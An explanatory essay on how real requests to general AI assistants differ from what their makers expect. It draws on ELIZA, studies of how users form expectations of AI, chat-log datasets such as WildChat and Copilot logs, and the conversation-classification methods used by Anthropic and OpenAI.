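# How real user requests differ from what the designers of general AI assistants expect

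## What an open-ended assistant is, and how its makers guess what it will be asked

An open-ended assistant is an AI system that takes any request in ordinary language, such as for a cover letter or a limerick, and has no fixed list of commands. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. The user writes a message, and a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it) writes a reply. The companies that build these assistants have to decide what to train and test them for before the public uses them. They base those decisions on a guess about what people will ask, which is always partly wrong.

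A telephone menu is the opposite of an open-ended assistant. A caller to a bank hears five options and presses a key, and the designers can follow every path before the line opens. Three levels of five options make 125 paths, which a tester could check in a few days. Early voice assistants accepted more varied wording but still had a fixed list of functions. People could ask for a ten-minute timer in several ways, but the software had to match their words to a function that a programmer had written. If they asked for something nobody had planned, they got an error message.

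An open-ended assistant answers requests its makers did not plan for. If someone pastes in a tenancy agreement, the assistant will explain it, well or badly, even though that use may appear in no design document. Testers cannot try every possible request. A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10^80 different twenty-word sequences, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, far too many sensible ones remain to test. The makers therefore learn what people will use the assistant for partly by releasing it.

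### ELIZA

This problem is about as old as conversational software. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA, which people used from a typewriter connected to a distant computer. As *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains, the program scanned a sentence for keywords and picked the highest-ranked one. It then tried the templates attached to that keyword until one fitted, cut the sentence into pieces, and put some of them into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could find "you" and "me", keep the word between them, and ask what made the user think it hated them. If it found no keyword, it replied with an empty remark or with something from earlier in the conversation. The keywords and templates made up a script, which was separate from the program itself. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws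 patients out by reflecting their own statements back to them.

ELIZA therefore accepted almost any text except the question mark, which the MIT computer read as a command to delete the line. But a script writer still had to predict what people would type. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) called the keyword lists "guesses about what significant words might appear". He made the guessing easier in two ways. First, his DOCTOR script played a psychiatrist, who can respond to a story about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant, so the program needed almost no knowledge of the world. Second, he told new users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role. When they left it, Weizenbaum reported, the replies got worse remarkably fast.

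Accounts differ on what Weizenbaum wanted to show with ELIZA. His 1966 paper opens with the hope that explaining the program will strip it of its magic. Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed him for her history of AI, described ELIZA as a simulation or caricature of a therapy session. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum never meant it as a chatbot and built it as a platform for studying how people interpret a machine. The evidence for this is fairly good. The 1966 paper's title includes the words "For the Study of Natural Language Communication", one passage proposes experiments, and an unpublished outline from the MIT archives contains more of them. One idea was to degrade the program's answers step by step and see when people stopped believing in it, but Weizenbaum never ran the experiments. Suchman (2026), in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, likewise describes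 ELIZA as a provocative probe into communication between people and machines. McCorduck's and Shrager's accounts are easier to reconcile than Shrager allows, since a caricature of a therapist can also be used to study how people interpret a machine.

People found their own uses for ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, asked to try it, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. In 1967 he told this story to show how well the program kept up its illusion, but in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he told it as a warning. Berry and Ciston (2024) quote the passage, in which he is "startled" at how quickly and deeply people became involved with DOCTOR. They also quote an interview in which he recalled psychiatrists around Cambridge urging him to develop it for their profession. Talbott (1995), in *And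 the Word Became Mechanical*, quotes another episode from the book. When Weizenbaum suggested that he might rig the system so he could read everyone's conversations, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. Others used ELIZA for teaching and research. Shrager describes a teaching project at MIT, and researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital who used the program to hold one side of a conversation steady while they studied the other.

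Most of the best-known evidence here is one man's recollection, and the widely reprinted sample conversation was tidied up before publication. Berry and Ciston found this by comparing the published text with a version dated March 1965, in which the patient hopes to get along with her father rather than her mother. They suspect that the "young lady" of the transcript may be a composite of several users.

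Weizenbaum had partly anticipated the reaction. In a 1962 article on a program for the board game gomoku, which Shrager reprints in part, he joked that one could measure an AI author's success by multiplying the share of observers fooled by the time they stayed fooled. He expected an illusion, but not that people would want it so much, or want it for themselves. Nobody knows what the secretary typed, and her words may have suited the script well, but her request for privacy suggests that she was no longer playing a part.

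### Behaviour that appears only when someone asks

ELIZA accepted any sentence but could do very little with it, so most of the surprises came from its users rather than from the program. A modern language model can do something with nearly every request, and its makers do not know in advance what it will do.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument. It grants that programs with open-ended inputs have existed for decades, but says the new models differ in how capable and broad they are. As developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a model's average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve, but particular abilities need not follow that curve. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit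 addition right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version managed 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. A developer who studies only small models can therefore miss an ability altogether. And since no one can try every input, an ability may go unnoticed in the finished model until someone happens to type a request that reveals it.

One of their examples involves an operator, meaning a business or developer that builds a product on another company's model and instructs it for that product. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, which was the game's scope, or the set of requests it was supposed to handle. The underlying model could still handle requests outside that scope, and players discovered that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. This in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

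In the other example, Ganguli and colleagues took a dataset on more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked language models of increasing size to predict who would reoffend. They chose this task partly because they think nobody should use a language model for it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm designed for the purpose. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS, although it made fewer such errors than COMPAS for both groups. Without race in the prompt, the model's ratio was 1.5. Both the ability and the bias appeared as the models grew, and nobody had intended to produce either.

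The experiment says little about real use, because the researchers had to think of the question themselves and their result doesn't indicate how many users would ever ask it. It does show that a model can have a consequential ability that no one has looked for. The models in the paper are now very old, but that hardly weakens the point, since more capable models have more abilities to discover.

If behaviour appears only when someone asks for it, developers should ask for more before release. Ganguli and colleagues recommend more red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and tools that search for new capabilities, because fixed test sets measure only the known ones. These methods help, but someone still has to decide where to look.

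### Where the makers' expectations come from

Those ideas come mostly from five places, and each has its own blind spot.

The simplest way for a product team to guess what an assistant will be asked is to list its intended uses, such as drafting emails, summarising documents and helping with code. This list describes the product as its sellers see it, and tends to leave out the small, odd or private jobs that people only think of once the text box is in front of them, such as settling an argument at dinner.

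Makers also use evaluations, which are tests of a model's ability or behaviour. The most common sort is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Questions with one right answer are easy to mark, so benchmarks contain many exam questions and programming problems but few requests like making a eulogy "a bit less stiff". Free writing, for instance, made up a much larger share of requests to GPT-3 than of the public test sets of the time.

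In a risk assessment, a team lists what could go badly wrong, such as the assistant helping with a weapon or a fraud, and tests for it. This is worth doing, but it only covers harms that someone has already named, and it can miss a slightly bad answer to an ordinary request that a million people make.

Pilot users are real people, which is a great advantage, but there are never many of them. If one user in 10,000 will ask for a certain thing, a pilot with 500 people has about a 5% chance of including even one such user, while a product with ten million users will have around a thousand. Pilot users have also usually volunteered, heard an explanation of what the product is for, and agreed to let someone watch. Weizenbaum's subjects were told to behave like patients, and the most telling session he reported began when the user asked him to leave the room.

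Staff testing is the quickest method and probably the most misleading about how users word their requests. Employees know roughly how the system works, so without noticing they write clear requests, supply the background it needs and avoid things they know it does badly. In many companies the same few people also write the list of uses, pick the benchmarks and brief the pilot users, so all five sources of expectation can reflect the same assumptions.

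### Three ways for requests to differ from the plan

Imagine a city library that puts an assistant on its website, built on another company's model. The library is the operator. It sets the scope as questions about the catalogue and about fines, and expects 80% of the first and 20% of the second. These shares are the request mix: how much of the total falls into each kind. In testing, the assistant gets 2% of catalogue questions wrong and 15% of questions about fines. To estimate the overall failure rate, the library multiplies each share by its failure rate and adds the results:

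0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 15% = 4.6%

**Known kinds of question arrive in different proportions.** The library raises its fines in the month of the launch, and 60% of the questions are about them. The failure rate becomes 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 15%, or 9.8%. It has more than doubled, although the assistant is as good as it was in testing. This is the easiest problem to fix on paper, because the library already has the numbers and only has to weight them differently.

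New kinds of request also appear. Suppose a visitor pastes in a letter from a landlord and asks whether the rent increase is legal. The library hasn't measured how often its assistant fails on such requests. If they grow to 5% of the total, they will add between zero and five percentage points to the overall failure rate, and more testing on catalogue questions won't narrow that range. Somebody also has to decide whether the library should answer legal questions at all. Microsoft faced a similar decision in 2023, when people started using its search assistant, Bing Chat, for entertainment.

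**Visitors phrase a known task differently.** The staff tested catalogue questions by typing a title and an author. A visitor writes "that blue one about the lighthouse my sister had, is it back yet". Someone sorting requests by subject would count this as a catalogue question and notice nothing unusual. But the 2% came from tidy questions, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for questions like this one. The library needs to rewrite its old tests in the words its visitors use.

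The landlord's letter and the lighthouse book are both off-distribution requests, which means that their kind or form was rare or absent in the data used to train or test the model. The extra questions about fines are not, because the library had tested plenty of those. A request can be off-distribution for the tests but not for the training data. For example, letters from landlords may be common in the text that the developer trained the model on but missing from the library's tests. The assistant might well give the visitor a good answer, but the library could not have known that from its tests.

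## How people decide what to ask

Someone using a general AI assistant for the first time sees an empty text box and has to guess what the assistant can do from a few tries and from what friends or advertisements have said. That guess shapes what they ask next, so the requests a developer sees depend partly on the answers its model has already given.

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant for a poem for his mother's birthday and likes it. He guesses that the assistant is good at writing in general, and a week later he asks for a letter of complaint to the gas company. That works too, so he pastes in the bill and asks whether the total is right. The assistant adds it up wrongly, and he notices. Now he has to guess what else it gets wrong. He might stop asking for sums, stop asking about money, or stop using the assistant altogether. If he had missed the mistake, he might have asked for help with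 his tax return next.

### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) found a way to measure how people decide which questions to give a model. In their framework, a person starts with a belief between 0 and 1 that the model will answer a question correctly. They revise that belief after seeing the model's answer to a different question, then use the model for questions where their belief is above some threshold. The researchers call the step from one answer to a guess about another the human generalisation function.

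In the library example, the request mix was simply a fact about the visitors. Here it depends on the model:

performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

The model is f, and h(x | f) is the share of people's use that goes to question x once they have some experience with that model. The last term is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A benchmark keeps the shares fixed, so a model that correctly answers every question another model does, plus some others, can never score lower. It can score lower when people choose the questions, because the shares then depend on the model.

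Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, and its user soon realises this and asks only arithmetic questions. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. Its user concludes that it can do all mathematics. If that user asks 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, 200 answers will be right and 100 wrong, while the first user asks 100 questions and gets no wrong answers. Many people would still prefer the second model, but someone who needs every answer to be right would prefer the first.

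To see how people generalise, the researchers paid participants on the survey site Prolific to judge pairs of questions from 79 benchmark tasks, which ranged from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to get one question right, saw how a model had answered the other, and could then change the estimate. The survey did not name a particular model. Participants kept their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and showed participants more of those. They collected 18,972 examples.

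BERT predicted fairly well which pairs of questions would change a person's belief, scoring 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. It estimated that a wrong answer changed people's expectations 46% of the time and a right answer 32%. When the model people were judging failed a chemistry question, they also doubted its knowledge of metabolism, but a correct answer about a television sitcom did not raise their expectations of its arithmetic.

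The researchers then put questions to eight models and checked whether the predicted beliefs matched the results. For a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, OpenAI's GPT-4 matched best, with a score of 0.569 against 0.466 for the weakest model, Alpaca. For a user who demands 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392. At that setting, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score mostly measures whether people would have doubted the model on those questions, and they doubted GPT-4 slightly too little.

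That reversal is weaker evidence than the calculus argument, which is a matter of logic. The gap is small and rests on 500 sampled pairs of exam-style questions. BERT also stood in for the users, so no real person relied on GPT-4 with bad results. But whatever the size of the effect, the framework implies that if a better model changes what people ask, a test its makers built from requests to the old model will have the wrong mix of questions.

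### Later experiments

People may guess badly partly because they assume that what is hard for a person is hard for a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%, but its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants asked to predict its results expected it to fail more often on problems that people find hard, and lowered their opinion of it most when it failed an easy one.

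In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw how each choice turned out. The best policy was to give the AI only the problems that humans found hard. This experience didn't correct people's first impression of the AI. After 60 rounds, 34% of those who saw an AI with a name and a typewriter effect gave it every problem, compared with 15% of those who saw a plain "black box".

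Their field experiment, which comes closer to ordinary use, showed about 900 current or expecting parents some useless answers from Dewey, a real chatbot for parenting questions. Some parents saw mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about car seat brands with advice on where to fit the seat. Others saw stranger mistakes, such as answering a car seat question with information about baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second actually used the chatbot. The two sets of answers were equally useless and the chatbot was mostly accurate, so an odd mistake can put people off asking questions it would have answered well.

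People also seem to expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated. Participants in the experiment behind *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected this even after they had seen otherwise. This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' survey, where for many pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. The two findings are compatible if people start with a general opinion of the AI that a single answer on a very different subject barely affects.

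People still find newer models hard to predict. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) tested how well people could predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were much closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic theory paper, still starts from the premise that a model can answer one prompt well and give a confident but wrong answer to a similar-looking one.

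People can form their first belief about an assistant before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 Americans one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. A landing page described the model accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before starting, people who had read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still there. When the task was to invent funny acronyms, people who had read the flattering description sent more and shorter messages, while those who had read the unflattering one wrote longer messages and worked with the model more. The quality of the results depended only on which model people actually used.

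Everyone in that experiment did the same three tasks, so it can't show whether a grander description leads people to make more kinds of request. None of these later experiments repeats the 99% comparison on a newer model. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to anticipate, and a new comparison would need to measure whether they are.

### Siri and the retreat to the weather

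Voice assistants show what can happen when these guesses are wrong. In *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users, most of them in Britain, between November 2014 and February 2015. Ten used Apple's Siri, five used Google Now and one used Microsoft's Cortana, including two who used both Siri and Google Now.

All but one of the users had started by playing. They asked for jokes and looked for the funny replies that programmers had hidden in the system, partly to find out what it could do. The jokes worked well because they had been written in advance, but users without technical knowledge took them as a sign of wider intelligence. When they moved on to useful tasks, most made up their minds about the assistant after it failed at an important one between two and six times. One woman gave Siri the benefit of the doubt before deciding "no, you're always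 going to be rubbish".

Few of the people interviewed gave up on their assistant entirely. The rest kept it for reminders, alarms and the weather, and shortened their sentences to keywords. One man tried several times to book cinema tickets, then never asked again. Several wouldn't let it make a phone call, for fear it would ring someone they hadn't spoken to in years. Half of those interviewed said they did not know what their assistant could do. Some of these assumed it could do very little, and others felt overwhelmed: "The things it can do are so broad that I just feel lost."

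Two users had a definite purpose for Siri, forgave its failures and went looking for new functions, while the others stopped looking after they met the same limits. One of the two worked in telecare and had bought an iPhone specifically to see whether Siri could help his clients, who had physical and mental health problems. The other taught Siri who his parents were and where they lived, so that it could remind him to ring his mother when he reached his father's house.

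Luger and Sellen's sample of fourteen volunteers is too small to show how common this was, and it excluded people who had abandoned their assistants, since all the volunteers called themselves regular users. But the study does give a plausible explanation. A user who can't tell what an assistant's limits are tries a few requests, some of which fail, and concludes that it can do much less than it actually can.

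### Do people narrow their requests now?

When Siri failed, users could tell, often because it offered a web search instead. Someone who gets a plausible answer from a language model may never discover that the model would have done better with another wording or another task. To see whether people still narrow what they ask, researchers need to follow the same users over time in conversation logs, which record what users wrote and what the assistant answered.

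Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied WildChat, a public collection of chat logs from a site that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for those logs. They analyzed 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. They split the first message of each session into the task, such as a story or a computer program, and the words around it, such as "please" or "can you". They then compared the meaning of each part with what the same user had sent before, and counted the part as a new type if it was different enough.

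After about five sessions, the average regular user had two to four ways of wording a request and rarely added another, but the number of different types of task they brought kept growing almost linearly. According to the researchers' fitted curves, a user's first 20 sessions contain about 14 types of task but only three or four types of wording. Users also didn't converge on a common style, which suggests that they weren't all discovering the best way to ask.

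Early habits lasted. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the early sessions shape the later ones, and they fitted a statistical model to separate this effect from the possibility that some people are just polite. The model probably can't separate the two completely, because the first five sessions also reflect how someone normally writes. The researchers also found that people with more varied early wording kept using the site for longer, but these people may have been keener from the start, and the researchers say that the logs cannot establish causes.

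In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Bing Copilot (formerly Bing Chat) from April to September 2024. They excluded anyone who had appeared in the data in the previous three months, so that most of the users they studied would be new. Because most people use Copilot on only a few days, they sampled about 250 users for each number of active days from one up to 50 or more. GPT-4o-mini sorted the conversations into nine purposes and thirty subjects.

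Individual users changed little, with their sentences growing only 6–10% longer. The changes across all users were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Heavy users already differed from light users in their first conversations. For example, programming made up about 9% of heavy users' conversations and 5% of light users'. So experience mostly does not explain why heavy users made more ambitious requests.

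Copilot users pursued roughly 10–30% fewer different purposes and subjects in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. When Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, they found that light and moderate users widened their range, while heavy users showed no significant change.

The two studies agree that people form habits early and keep them. Much of the apparent contradiction in their results on the range of tasks comes from how they counted. Zhu and colleagues kept a running total, which can only rise, and used narrow categories. Hicke and Tomlinson started a new count each quarter and used broad categories. Someone who asks for a sonnet, then a limerick, then a short story could be counted as trying new tasks by the first method and as repeating one task by the second.

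As a group, WildChat's users resemble Copilot's heaviest users more than its lightest ones, and Hicke and Tomlinson warn against treating WildChat's users as typical. Hicke and Tomlinson could identify these users only by a scrambled internet address, so they may have counted one person as several or several people as one. The Copilot result deserves more weight as evidence of what ordinary people do.

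Users' requests became a tenth to a third less varied, a much milder narrowing than that described by Siri's users, who fell back on alarms and the weather. The cause may differ too, since the logs don't show whether users settled on a few good uses or gave up on others in disappointment. Both sets of logs are also old compared with current assistants.

### Why requests widen

Across all users, requests became more ambitious. In six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of requests to Copilot, while research and writing grew. One explanation is that people try more kinds of task when an assistant seems able to do anything. The experiments support part of this, since people do extend their trust from one task to related ones, but none of them counted how many kinds of request people went on to make.

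For Copilot, a changing population explains more. Hicke and Tomlinson compared people who used it on only one to four days, grouped by when they had started, and found that later arrivals already behaved differently. In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), newer users also sent longer inputs than earlier ones, although input length doesn't show what they were asking about. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) reports that ChatGPT's early users were disproportionately male, but that by July 2025 the gender gap had narrowed dramatically and use was growing faster in lower-income countries. Comparing requests from 2023 and 2025 therefore partly means comparing different people.

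This doesn't fully rule out the first explanation. Newcomers may ask for different things because they have different jobs and lives, or because they have heard from earlier users what the assistant can do. In the second case, how general the assistant seems still affects what people ask, but they get that impression from others before they first use it.

Individuals may also change more over longer periods. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, covering just over three years. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves, rather than asking for information or handing over a task, grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. This share also grew among the same people over time, so the increase can't be due only to new users. The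 participants were paid online workers who agreed to share their histories, and they may not be typical, but a change this slow could easily fail to show up in six months of Copilot logs.

The effects of new features and better models are harder to separate from the other explanations. People can only ask about a photograph once the product accepts photographs. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* attributes the growing activity of existing users to "improved models and new use-case discovery", which combines two of the competing explanations. Zhu and colleagues have slightly better evidence. When 246 WildChat users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became varied again, much as it had been at the beginning. However, these users chose to switch, and the test covered how they asked rather than what they asked for.

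The effect of price has the least evidence of all. A free assistant lets people try a silly or doubtful request at no charge, and a monthly limit might make people save their questions for serious work. But none of these studies varied what people paid. WildChat was free and its users were adventurous, but it was also hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, which would attract adventurous users whether or not the assistant was free.

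Researchers could directly test whether people make more kinds of requests when an assistant seems general. They would give new users the same model at the same price, show half of them a wide range of examples and the other half a single use, and then not intervene for several months. If the first group made more kinds of requests of their own, it would be because the assistant seemed more general to them.

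## How conversation logs are collected and counted

Comparing what people ask with what a company planned for requires collecting conversations, sorting them into categories and counting them. Any collection leaves some people out. Different reasonable ways of sorting and counting the conversations can double or halve the measured share of a given type of request.

### Where the conversations come from

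Some public collections consist of conversations that people chose to share. ShareGPT was a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public link, and researchers gathered about 94,000 of these conversations. People tend to publish a conversation because it is funny or impressive, or because a colleague might need it, and they are less likely to publish one about a private matter such as their divorce.

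Researchers can also offer a free assistant in return for the logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from a site where visitors could talk to many models and compare them. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice to the collection and sharing of their data. Between April 2023 and May 2024 the site stored 2.7 million turns, each a request with its reply. The researchers joined these into conversations by matching the text, IP address and browser details. They released 1,039,785 conversations and kept 14,743 back for a benchmark. The collection has no GPT-4 conversations from July to October 2023, because that chatbot's budget ran out.

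Zhao and colleagues compared the three collections, using OpenAI's moderation filter to flag toxic messages:

| | Conversations | Turns in English | User turns flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | 92% | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 78% | 3.08% |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | 53% | 6.05% |

The filter flagged WildChat's users almost forty times as often as ShareGPT's. This must be partly because people don't publish what embarrasses them. But WildChat probably overstates how common flagged content is. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat needed no login and lacked the usual limits on use, and that its visitors were probably more technical than average. LMSYS-Chat-1M is skewed by the many conversations in which people test what a model can do. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat each drew people to a separate free site, so they mostly miss those who were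 content with the assistant they already had. All three collections mostly miss people who didn't want strangers to read their messages.

The companies hold far more conversations than any volunteer project, and theirs come from ordinary customers, but they exclude many before counting. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes a monthly sample of 100,000 ChatGPT messages. The sample excludes deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and people who gave their age as under 18 or opted out of having their messages used for training. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, also excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it therefore probably understates business and technical use. Anthropic's first large study of Claude excluded its business customers and every operator that builds on its models. Neither company's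 figures would include the library's assistant.

Some of these exclusions remove requests that an assistant's maker would not have expected. People delete conversations they regret, and companies ban accounts that break their rules. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 Claude conversations by outside academics, Anthropic first removed the conversations that broke its usage policies. Because these made up less than 5% of the total, removing them barely changes the measured share of coding questions, but it would seriously distort a count of misuse.

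Separate studies cover some of the missing business traffic. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) analyses ChatGPT Enterprise, and *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) analyses Microsoft's M365 Copilot, excluding educational institutions and data that Microsoft keeps isolated within the EU. Google has also published a usage study. The economist David Deming, who co-authored OpenAI's study, has reviewed it alongside Google's and Anthropic's.

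The remaining approach is to ask a panel of people for their histories. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, or about one a week for each person. Because the researchers know something about the participants, they can compare groups such as mothers and fathers, which is impossible with WildChat. The panel leaves out other countries, other assistants, and anyone unwilling to share a year of private conversations.

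### How Clio groups conversations

A company needs a way to sort millions of logged conversations that its staff should not read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Anthropic built for this. The example of the tenant who pastes in a landlord's letter, this time to Claude, shows how the tool works.

Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. An ordinary program can record some of them, such as the number of turns. Others require a language model to answer a question, such as what task the user wants done. The model answers with a short summary, under instructions to leave out private details, so a request that includes a letter with names and a street address becomes something like "asks whether a rent increase is legal".

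Next, Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard method called k-means sorts the summaries into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats until the centres barely move. The rent question ends up near questions about deposits and evictions, even though no one defined tenancy as a category in advance.

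Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description for the group. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad headings and work down to thousands of narrow ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

Clio runs two more privacy checks before an analyst sees anything. It discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and then a model reads the remaining descriptions and deletes those that still contain private information. Anthropic's definition of private information includes anything that would identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

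To test how well Clio sorts conversations, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial ones in several languages from a known list of categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. These conversations were easy to sort because each had a clear subject, whereas a real one may move from a cover letter to the user's back pain. They also checked a run on 5,000 real Claude conversations for privacy and found no private information in the final groups.

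Clio's main attraction is that it can find uses nobody had listed. Its thousands of groups included people interpreting their dreams, using Claude as the game master in tabletop role-playing games, and modelling traffic flow. An analyst can also colour the map of groups by another facet, such as how often Claude refused, and examine any patch that stands out. Anthropic used this method to find a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. The abuse became visible only when thousands of requests were grouped together, because a single request for a bland web article is not suspicious.

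The analyst still decides which question the model answers about each conversation, and the groups depend on that choice. A student panicking over calculus is grouped with other calculus students if the question is about the task, but with people panicking about other things if it is about the user's mood. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* uses questions that academics wrote and tried on 10,000 WildChat conversations before Anthropic ran them on Claude's traffic.

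### OpenAI's fixed labels

OpenAI sorts sampled messages using a predefined list of 24 labels, such as translation, cooking and computer programming. Its software first removes personal details from each message and separates the message from the account. GPT-5 mini, a language model used here as a classifier, then assigns the message one label, using up to ten earlier messages for context, with each message cut off at 5,000 characters. OpenAI then merges the labels into seven broad topics.

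The model follows other instructions to classify whether a message is part of someone's work, and whether the user is asking for information, wants something done, or is simply expressing something. It follows another to match messages to 332 work activities from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs.

OpenAI checked the classifier by comparing its labels with human labels for messages from WildChat, which researchers may read. A post on the blog *Thoughtful Technologist* points out that this check was small and shaky. It covered 149 conversations, and the human labellers agreed with one another on topic at a kappa of only 0.46. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For how well the conversation had gone, kappa was 0.13, barely better than chance.

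The figure for topic is low partly because some requests fit more than one label. "Make this email to my landlord firmer" could be editing or personal writing, and sensible people will choose differently. This limits what the check can prove, because a model can't be shown to be right more often than people agree on the right label. The totals might still be accurate if the disagreements cancel out, but if the model consistently favours one of two neighbouring labels, a published share could be off by several points in the same direction every month.

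The instructions tell the model to judge the last message, which is whichever one OpenAI sampled, with the earlier ones as context. The blog also objects that a work conversation ending in "thanks" would therefore count as personal. This will sometimes happen, but the sampled message usually won't be the user's goodbye. A label for a single message still can't describe the whole conversation.

### What each method can find

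A fixed list is better for tracking a known kind of request over time, because a label such as translation keeps the same definition. Other researchers can also reuse the list. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applied OpenAI's published instructions to WildChat. Clio's groups depend on the conversations it analyzes, so a group may split or merge in the next run even if what people want hasn't changed.

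A fixed list of topics handles new uses badly. OpenAI's list has a label for "other", but OpenAI tells the model that it "should be pretty rare", which pushes the model towards a familiar label. A request for an AI girlfriend counts under games and role-play because the instructions give it as an example of that topic. If thousands of people began using ChatGPT to rehearse a difficult conversation with a parent, the published data would show a small rise in an existing topic.

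Clio would probably find those rehearsals if enough people were doing them. Its privacy rules delete small groups, so it can't report a use that only a handful of accounts share. A maker worried about a rare and dangerous request would do better to write a classifier for it and run that on every conversation, but this only works if the maker has already thought of the request.

Results from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are hard to compare even when all three match conversations to the same catalogue, O*NET. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic reports specific tasks, Microsoft reports broader activities, and OpenAI groups its activities into still broader ones.

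### Two counts of health

How broadly a category is defined can affect its share of requests more than the counting method does. Zhao and colleagues classified 61.9% of a sample of English WildChat conversations as "assisting or creative writing". Two Washington Post reporters sorted 458 queries from the same collection and classified 21% as creative writing and role-play, according to Willison (2024). The reporters had separate categories for homework and for work, which presumably included many of the essays and emails.

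Rutgers University has published two figures, 10.2% and 22%, for the share of its panel's conversations that are about health. For the lower figure, a language model read only the user's messages and chose one main subject for each conversation from 28 options, so the shares add up to 100%. "Health and medicine" had the largest share. For the higher figure, a classifier read every conversation and decided whether it was about health at all, counting emotional support as health.

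It would be easy to assume that emotional support explains the difference. It made up 20% of the health conversations in the wider count, which is 4.4% of all conversations:

0.20 × 22% = 4.4%

Without it, the wider count would still be 17.6%, compared with 10.2%. Most of the gap must therefore come from conversations that the first method put in another category. For example, a request for a week of dinners from someone who mentions having diabetes is mainly about cooking, but a high-sugar meal plan would be bad for their health.

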